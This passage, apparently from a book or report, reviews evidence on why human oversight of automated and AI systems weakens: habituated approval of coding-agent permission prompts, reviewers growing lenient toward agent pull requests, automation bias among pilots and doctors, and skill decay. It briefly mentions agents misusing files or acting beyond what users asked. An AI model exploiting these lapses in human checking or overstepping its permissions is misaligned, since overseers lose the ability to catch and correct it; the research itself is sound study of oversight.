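Her estimate of the error rate is one half before she has seen any outputs, one in ten after 8 clean ones and one in 100 after 98. After 398 it is one in 400, and one more clean output takes it lower. In the earlier example, checking was no longer worthwhile once the error rate fell below one in 400. So she could conclude that she should stop checking after about 400 clean outputs, and a busy programmer may answer that many requests from an AI agent in a few days.

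The calculation assumes that a clean output is correct, but "clean" usually means only that nobody noticed an error. Suppose the machine makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, a true error rate of 1%, and the supervisor catches 80% of the errors in whatever she checks. If she checks everything, she finds 8. With k errors found in n outputs, the same method estimates the error rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 9/1,002, or about 0.9%, close to the true rate.

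If she checks only one output in ten and counts the rest as clean, she will find about one error, and her estimate will fall to 2/1,002, or roughly one in 500. The machine's actual error rate hasn't changed and is still four times the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile, but her estimate makes it look safe to stop. The less she checks, the fewer errors she finds, which seems to justify checking even less.

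She can avoid the trap by counting only the outputs she checked. One error in 100 checks gives an estimate of 2/102, or about one in 50, and even no errors in 100 checks gives one in 102. Either estimate is high enough to justify further checking. The 398 clean outputs in the example must therefore all be outputs that someone examined. Even then, the machine will seem slightly more reliable than it is, because she misses a fifth of the errors in the outputs she checks.

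Some errors are obvious without checking, such as a program crash, and these help her correct her estimate. But a bank may never find out that it turned away an applicant who would have repaid the loan. The calculation also holds only if the error rate stays the same and the outputs are similar. Four hundred harmless requests to list files are weak evidence that a request to delete a database is safe, or that an agent will behave the same way after its maker updates it.

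### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people check an AI coding agent's commands. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not have run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

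Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, but 50 harmless prompts could also tire people out or persuade them that the agent is safe. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures also compare different people. Those who click through prompts without reading tend to reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the outset. Anthropic did not say how it chose when to show each tester the dangerous command, or how many testers were in each group.

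The decline within sessions also explains very little of the overall result. If everyone had done as well as the testers who met the command early, about 179 people would have caught it instead of 143, which would have prevented only 36 of the 910 misses. Most testers were already approving dangerous commands near the start, and some may have brought the habit from years of dismissing dialog boxes.

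Other testers may have seen no reason to care, because the project was artificial and the files were not theirs. Approving everything was therefore close to sensible under the rule for when a check is worth making. People working on their own code would probably be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", but the caption on its chart, as transcribed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), calls them "paid developers". A tester who doesn't know what a command does may read it carefully and still approve it.

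Anthropic also had an interest in a poor result for the humans, because it published the test to explain why it was replacing human approval with an automated check by default. The result is too lopsided to dismiss for that reason, but an independent team should repeat the test with programmers working on their own projects.

Anthropic also reported that its customers approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts, though its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%. This proves little by itself, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, so they are evidently willing to say no. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, whereas hardly anyone has a preference about how an agent lists a directory. Plans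 also come up less often than single commands. Habituation would produce this contrast between plans and prompts, but some of it would probably exist anyway.

### When bad requests are common

People catch far more unwanted actions when those actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without a software background approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant over an imaginary day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants blocked these 59.6% of the time. The figure rises to about 68% without a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed and many people would welcome.

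Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, found a similar rate in a browser game he made, in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats. Across about 40,000 plays, the average player caught two-thirds of the threats, and 7% of players approved everything.

The gap between roughly 60% or more and 13.6% is about what one would expect from the rare-target effect, but the tasks were very different. Wauters's players knew their job was to spot threats, and Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions, while Anthropic's testers had a coding project to work on. Nobody has yet varied only the number of dangerous commands, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from rarity.

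Still, the comparison suggests that a company that tests its reviewers with an exercise in which a third of the requests are bad will overestimate how well they check requests in their everyday work.

### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% believed they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend not to notice a habit forming.

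The interviews show signs of all three causes. One practitioner described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, which sounds like habituation. Another found it exhausting to pay attention to each request. Others became more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with a particular agent, which is updating. Some said there were too many requests to go through, which is a workload problem that even somebody fresh, alert and suspicious would have.

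People also don't relax equally about every request. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible use of attention if they do what they say, but a person has to read a request to find out that it is unexpected. Seven in eight of the Anthropic testers approved a request that was both dangerous and out of place.

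Paying more attention doesn't always help, because an approval prompt may leave out the information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, it might show a routine-looking command to run a setup script when the harmful instructions were inside the script. Because people chose to post these reports, they can't show how common either problem is, but they do show that some bad approvals aren't caused by declining care, since the user lacked the information to make a good decision even on the first day of using the agent.

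### Four hundred code reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a decline in checking during real work. They used public records of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that AI agents submitted to popular open-source projects in the first seven months of 2025. A human reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or just comment. Their sample was 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

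The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving and 28% became less so. As reviewers gained experience, their comments on specific lines of code also fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Yet the median time a pull request waited for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time on each item, and that reflexive habituation under a growing workload fits the pattern best.

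The study also reports a larger figure, based on pooling all the reviews and dividing them into tenths by how experienced the reviewer was at the time. Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Part of this rise could come from a changing mix of reviewers. Only 52 of the 400 did 50 or more reviews. If the tenths are based on the raw number of reviews each person had done, the last tenth would consist entirely of reviews by these 52, who may have been more lenient all along.

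Any such effect appears modest. The first five tenths average about 29% and the last five about 37%, close to the result of comparing earlier and later reviews. If the effect is modest, the 14.5-point difference is larger mainly because it compares the very beginning with the very end. The safest figure is a rise of 6.1 points, from 30.5% to 36.6%, calculated by weighting every reviewer equally, however many reviews they did.

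A harder problem is that the code may have got better. The agents' makers updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. They offer several reasons to doubt that better code explains the rise, none of them decisive:

- The typical pull request did not get smaller, but a change can stay the same size and have fewer bugs.
- Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about everything. But it is also what would happen if the agents improved and the humans did not.
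- People who reviewed several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts, so one agent's improvement can't explain the rise. Several agents may have improved at once, though.
- A statistical model linked approval to a reviewer's experience much more than to the date. But the two always increase together for any one person, and with a median of 17 reviews each there is not much data to separate them.

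Yu and colleagues put most weight on the comments. They argue that if reviewers had come to trust the agents for good reason, approvals would have risen while inspection stayed just as close, whereas the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But this pattern is partly built into the measures, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to complain about than one who only comments on it or sends it back. Comments would therefore fall as approvals rose even if everyone read every line. Better code would also attract fewer comments.

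The reviewers became more approving of AI-written code, but the study can't show whether they were wrong to. Bug counts would help settle this. If the changes they approved late in the period caused more bugs than those they approved early, the reviewers had relaxed too much.

### Experienced users of coding agents

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of how people use its coding agent. New users let the agent run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

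Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve every step, so they rarely have to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Salerno and colleagues found the same styles of work. Of their respondents, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result after it has finished.

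This is good evidence that experienced users still pay some attention, since they have to notice what an agent is doing to interrupt it. It doesn't show that they pay as much attention as beginners. A beginner who dislikes a step can refuse it at the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption, so the rise from 5% to 9% may only mean that experienced users interrupt the agent where beginners would refuse a step. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In 17% of them the user stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough to continue on their own.

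The change in approvals is equally ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes trust building steadily, but notes that the agent asks for approval of every action by default. Some users may have wanted the agent to act more independently from the start and taken a while to find the setting. People who had bad experiences with the agent are also less likely to reach their 750th session.

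Stepping in later gives weaker protection against some errors. It works well if an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, because the user can stop it and restore the old version. But an agent can delete a folder or send a password to a stranger in under a second, before the user can stop it.

### Drivers over several weeks

A driver has even less time to step in. Cars with partial automation steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on some roads, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Half drove a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. By the end, drivers using this feature were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both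 hands off the wheel.

Tiredness on a long drive can't easily explain a change over weeks. The drivers may have grown used to the car's small corrections, or decided after a month without trouble that it could drive safely without supervision. A trouble-free month is weak evidence of that, because if the system fails dangerously once in 100,000 miles, nearly every driver will go a month without seeing such a failure.

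In a later study by the institute, 14 people drove Teslas for a month. The cars reminded them to pay attention, and drivers usually responded within seconds. But as they learned how the reminders worked, they more often looked away, took their hands off the wheel and did other things.

Although other studies found that drivers became less attentive, MIT researchers who recorded Tesla owners on ordinary trips concluded in 2019 that they stayed fairly vigilant, because they took over promptly in tricky situations. However, the researchers had looked at moments when drivers switched the automation off. A driver who failed to notice a hazard but was lucky enough to avoid a crash would not have switched it off, so the method misses such lapses, just as the supervisor misses errors by counting every uncaught one as a clean output.

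On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The employee was streaming a television programme on her phone. She was looking down for most of the last few seconds and looked up about one second before the impact.

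The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. Nobody can say how much habituation or a good record contributed to that failure. She had driven the same test route many times, but she chose to start a television programme, whereas habituation gradually weakens a person's response to a prompt without any decision.

The investigators also blamed Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency. The company had put two people in each car, but removed the second a few months before the crash. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was in control, and relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software could not. A camera recorded the operator's face, but her managers rarely looked at the recordings.

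## Why people follow advice that is wrong

An alert supervisor can still follow a wrong recommendation, even with the evidence against it on the next screen. This automation bias differs from the inattention of the Uber car's operator, who missed a hazard because she was looking at her phone. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives three likely causes of the bias.

People follow wrong advice partly to save effort. They tend to settle for the easiest way of reaching a decision that seems good enough, and reading a recommendation is easier than reading six gauges. Another reason is that they credit the machine with superior ability, so they give its advice the weight of an expert's. They may also share responsibility with the machine, much as they do with human colleagues. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the example of cheering and clapping, where each person makes less noise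 in a group than alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

The remedy depends on the cause. If people are saving effort, putting the contrary evidence directly in front of them should be enough. That won't help much if they think the machine is more reliable than they are, because they will discount the evidence. If they feel they can put some of the blame on the machine, holding them personally accountable should make them more careful.

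### Students with and without an aid

The best-known experiment appears in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation on a PC. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

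The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these, while students without it missed only 3%. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. These commission errors have no comparison group, since students without the aid had no instructions to follow.

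The aided students still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, they got about 11 more correct than the others on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. The aid therefore added 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right and removed 0.52 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the error rate, the aid would do more good than harm until it was wrong about one time in five. This estimate is rough, because the researchers counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event. It also treats all errors as equally serious, although missing an engine fire is far worse than missing a map marker.

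The aid announced 94% of events, but the students' average guess was 81%, so overestimating its reliability can't explain why they relied on it so much. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors. Those who said it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and markers made more errors of both kinds. But they answered these questions after the session, and some may have been trying to explain what they had just done.

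### Not looking, or not believing

A student who obeys a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have read it and believed the computer instead. To separate these possibilities, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, and each version stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

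Participants mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they had no significant preference for the computer. When both sources are in the same paragraph, checking takes no effort and the bias disappears. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, which supports the effort explanation.

The result is limited evidence. The average combined students who leaned towards the computer with students who leaned towards the gauges. The students were reading scenarios, so they didn't have to hold a joystick steady or act within a few seconds, and they were given exact percentages that real instruments don't come with. The study also leaves out a third possibility, that people look at the gauge without taking it in, as they did when the gauges lay on top of the joystick task.

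### A false fire warning

Professional pilots make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator with a computerised cockpit. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the computer's warning message. During the flight, the message appeared without any of the other signs, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine.

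The pilots shut down the engine even though they knew the right rule. According to Aviation Today, they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers undercut the defence that the shutdown was a sensible precaution because an engine fire can be deadly.

Some of them may have believed they had followed it, because 67% recalled supporting signs that had not been there. The mind seems to fill in what normally accompanies a fire. A pilot who says she checked may sincerely believe it and be wrong, so testimony is poor evidence of what people looked at. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty may have misremembered in the same way. He described comparing the ship's two receivers, but the ship's track suggests he can't have.

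There was no group of pilots without the warning system. A separate study mentioned in Aviation Today did have a comparison. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

In the same experiment, Mosier and colleagues made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This might mean that a sense of responsibility protects people, or just that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. If a sense of responsibility does protect people, employers still have to find a way to create it, which the experimenters failed to do.

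A second person doesn't necessarily help either. Skitka ran the students' simulation again with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors. On average, participants missed about 31% of the events the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, they would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the pairs should have missed far fewer. Social loafing could explain why they didn't. But the researchers had also given each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems, so they may have been too busy to help. Shared responsibility has the weakest support of the three causes.

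### Cancers the computer did not mark

Radiologists have used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms since long before the current wave of AI. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study in which 20 experienced readers used such a tool to examine 60 women's mammograms. Thirty of the women had cancer. The researchers chose cases so that the tool failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers correctly, marking either the wrong place or nothing.

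The readers caught only 52% of the cancers, so the researchers wondered whether the cancers were too hard to see. They recruited 19 other readers to examine the same mammograms without the tool. On mammograms that the tool had left unmarked, these readers caught 46% of the cancers, compared with 21% for readers who had the tool. The cancers were hard to see, but the absence of marks made readers with the tool more likely to miss them. Because the researchers added the second group later, they could not assign readers to the groups at random, though the two groups had similar experience and qualifications.

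The readers had some reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. The tool put marks on 73% of the healthy cases, so seeing none was unusual. Most of the readers' experience with the tool came from an earlier trial in which it had missed about a third of cancers, and the researchers tried to keep them from noticing that it was now missing two-thirds. But the readers were instructed to look at the films in the normal way first and the marks afterwards. A reader who did that should already have spotted many of the cancers.

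A small average effect can hide harm of this kind. In the earlier trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without the tool, and it made no significant difference overall. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013). The tool raised the 44 weaker readers' detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six best readers' detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points. That is about 32 detections gained in 1,980 readings and 13 lost in 90. The best readers have the most to lose because they can find cancers that the tool can't. However, the researchers chose these groups after seeing the data, and six readers is a very small sample, so the finding needs to be replicated.

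Later experiments found similar effects. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes one in which ten British breast-screening readers each read the same 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The same people read in both conditions, so a difference between groups can't explain the drop.

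Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced, so expertise reduced the drop by about half at most.

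These findings do not mean that AI makes breast screening worse. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Most of the AI's outputs in the trial were right, whereas researchers deliberately fill laboratory test sets with errors to see how people respond to wrong outputs and how much damage those outputs can do.

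### Heart sounds and a failing AI

An AI that worked well when a hospital bought it may stop working, for instance because of a software fault. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI advising them had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set the advice by hand to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

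In the first block, participants got 81.5% right, less than they would have scored by accepting all the advice. At 60% and 50% reliability, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people judging without it. In the last block, they got 58.3% right, though someone who had noticed that the advice was now always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly whether it had changed.

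Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. If automation bias were only a way of saving effort, answering first should have removed most of it, because they had already done the work. But in the last block this group got 52.1% right, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be chance, but there is no sign that answering first helped.

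When people judged before seeing the advice, their first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. They had often reached the right answer and then given it up. The mismatched pictures probably didn't cause this, since participants saw the same pictures when they gave their first answers.

Participants may have followed wrong advice less out of laziness than because they believed the AI was more capable than they were. They became less confident in their own first answers during the session, even though those answers were no worse. Their trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

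They did have a way to find out. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of recordings correctly and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with the AI on two or three recordings in ten when it is 90% reliable, and on eight in ten when it is always wrong. A doctor who kept count would notice the change, but people rarely keep count, and a single disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. A real malfunction may also be more gradual than this one, or come and go, which would make it even harder to spot.

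People may not trust machines more than they trust human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. Much of automation bias may be the ordinary tendency to defer to someone who seems knowledgeable.

This deference doesn't depend much on what people think of AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most doctors, whether or not they considered the AI reliable, gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them, so the results of following the wrong label seemed to confirm it.

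There is therefore good evidence that people follow wrong advice to save effort in some situations and because the machine seems a better judge in others. People who are operating a joystick at the same time often don't look at the evidence against the advice, while people who have examined it may still decide that the machine's judgment is better than their own.

### Faulty advice from language models

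A language model can explain its advice in fluent prose, which might make errors easier to catch or more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted a serious error into the suggestions for three cases.

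Doctors given sound suggestions scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those given some flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The second group saw errors in only three of their six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

But the comparison group had good advice, and nobody worked without advice. Part of the gap therefore comes from the help that good advice gave the comparison group. The trial shows that the quality of advice matters a great deal, even to trained doctors, but it can't show that bad advice left them worse off than no advice would have.

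*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a better comparison, in which an AI suggested diagnoses while doctors talked to simulated patients, and the researchers sometimes hid the suggestions. When the AI was wrong, doctors made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see its suggestion (57%) and 19 of the 47 where they couldn't (40%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors and AI evidently tend to misdiagnose the same patients, so anyone who counts every agreement with a wrong suggestion as automation bias will greatly overestimate it.

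How a model presents its answer can matter more than whether it gives reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), people reading radiology cases followed wrong diagnoses 25–31% of the time when the model used a standard format and 63–80% of the time when it gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. Perhaps such a list makes people think the alternatives have already been properly considered. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) also reports that showing doctors a model's reasoning did not protect them from its misleading answers, though the study's estimates were very imprecise.

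Doctors do seem to use information about which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors received suggestions from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, which suggests that some doctors who follow bad advice would reject it if they could tell it from good advice.

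Many of these doctors were working on invented patients, so their mistakes could not harm anyone. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) found that people's accuracy in a face-matching task fell steeply when an AI gave wrong answers, but notes that people may agree with an AI more readily when a mistake has no consequences. Doctors treating real patients have more reason to be careful, but they also have less time.

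### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct advice. Research summarised in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* has found that people sometimes avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it weakens when people have a little control over the result. In other studies, people give an algorithm's advice a lot of weight, particularly when they aren't experts.

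Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have asked it poor questions, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

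*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helped cardiologists diagnose a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. They didn't need to ask the AI any questions. It correctly identified all 100 severe cases among 200 heart scans, but the cardiologists diagnosed the condition no more often with its help than without it. They did refer more patients for further tests, so they hadn't ignored it completely. Only five cardiologists took part, and one of the study's listed affiliations is Echo IQ, a company that sells AI for heart scans, though such a company probably wouldn't have wanted this result.

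AI has helped more with mammograms than with open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this is because its advice on mammograms is easier to check. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot. A doctor checking a diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning, so she may find it no easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one. This remains a hypothesis, but it would explain how people can both reject good advice and accept bad advice, as the heart-sound participants did.

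*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. This makes sense if people who are better than the AI at a task can also tell when to ignore it. However, a combination can do worse than the better of the two and still improve on people working alone.

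### Why keep a checker who is less accurate than the machine?

A competent person can make a good machine's results worse. If the doctor judges 80% of recordings correctly and an AI judges 90% correctly, with unrelated errors, they will disagree on 26 recordings in 100. The AI will be right on 18 of those and the doctor on 8. The pair scores 90% if she always defers to the AI, 80% if she always overrules it, and 85% if she tosses a coin. To beat 90%, she has to overrule the AI in more cases where she is right than where she is wrong, even though she is wrong in 18 of the disagreements and right in only 8.

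If the AI breaks down and gets everything wrong, the person checking its advice will be right every time she disagrees with it. Deferring to the AI is then the worst thing she can do, even though it was the best policy while the AI worked. The reason to keep her is that she might notice that the AI has failed.

Whether a human reviewer is worth the errors she adds depends on the stakes. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 cases a year and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those errors, but she also overrules the machine in 2% of the 9,900 cases it got right, which adds 198 errors. The total rises from 100 to 248. If every error costs the same, her review adds the cost of 148 errors a year, plus her salary.

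Suppose the machine also has a serious breakdown about once a year, costing 1,000 if nobody catches it in time. If she catches half of these breakdowns, she saves 500 a year on average and is well worth keeping, even though she lowers accuracy every ordinary week. If she catches only one in eight, which was the share of heart-sound participants who mentioned the decline without prompting, she saves an average of 125 a year and does more harm than good.

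Schlicker and colleagues propose two ways to define successful oversight. Either the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should do no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first test when the AI worked well and the second when it worked badly. Neither test quite suits a reviewer whose job is to catch rare breakdowns, because both measure accuracy across all cases. Her employer needs to know what share of breakdowns she catches, which her ordinary results won't show. In the example, a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be 99% accurate in a normal year, while the one who catches half of the breakdowns would be 97.5% accurate and look like the worse employee.

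## Skill loss among pilots and other operators

A reviewer can catch a machine's failures only while she still knows how to do the work. Bainbridge argued that automation would erode that ability, but did not measure the loss. The best measurements come from airline pilots, because autopilots took over most of their flying decades ago and researchers can use simulators to test what pilots can still do without them.

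### How skills fade without use

Most of what psychologists know about skill decay comes from people who simply stopped practising. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from such experiments. Typically, people learned a task, took a test, went without practice for a while and took the test again. The researchers expressed the loss as an effect size:

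d = (average score after the gap − average score just after training) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out people's scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1 means the average person after the gap does worse than 84% of people did just after training.

The average loss was −0.95. People lost nothing within a day. The loss was −1.01 for gaps of up to a week, −1.52 for one to two weeks, −0.65 for one to three months, and −1.27 for more than a year. The figures go up and down because each comes from different experiments with different tasks, and only three results cover more than a year, not because people regain a skill when they leave it unused for longer.

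In their discussion, Arthur and colleagues put the skill loss after a year at d = −1.4, which means that the average person did worse than about 92% of people had done just after training. They took it to mean that people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, which makes the loss sound mild.

Skill loss was greater on cognitive tasks, which need problem-solving or decisions (−1.15), than on physical tasks, which need strength or coordination (−0.75). Accuracy also fell much more (−1.00) than speed (−0.32), so someone out of practice may work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes. Contrary to earlier reviews, Arthur and colleagues found that people forget continuous tasks, such as steering, faster than fixed sequences, such as the checks before a flight. But they counted problem-solving as a continuous task too, so their category mixes flying an aircraft with working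 out what is wrong with it.

These figures may exaggerate the loss for experienced workers. About 88% of the results came from laboratories, and half involved gaps of a week or less. People who have only just learned a task probably forget it faster than people who have done it for years. Earlier reviewers thought that overlearning (practising well beyond the first success) protected a skill more than anything else. The 1998 analysis had too little data on overlearning to show much about its effect.

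A newer analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used 1,344 results on skills that involve movement. It found that people who stopped practising had lost half of their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months.

### Steering the aircraft and keeping track of it

A pilot who flies without automation has to read the instruments and move the controls, which is mostly hand-eye coordination. She also needs the mental skills to know where the aircraft is and what comes next, and to notice when an instrument is wrong. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. Those who had learned the hand-eye skills well kept most of them, but the group's mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

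An airline pilot who uses an autopilot can still practise her skills. She can switch it off now and then, and she exercises her mental skills whenever she checks the flight computer's navigation, as she is supposed to do on every flight. If she becomes complacent and stops checking, she loses that mental practice, so complacency can lead to deskilling even in someone who flies every week.

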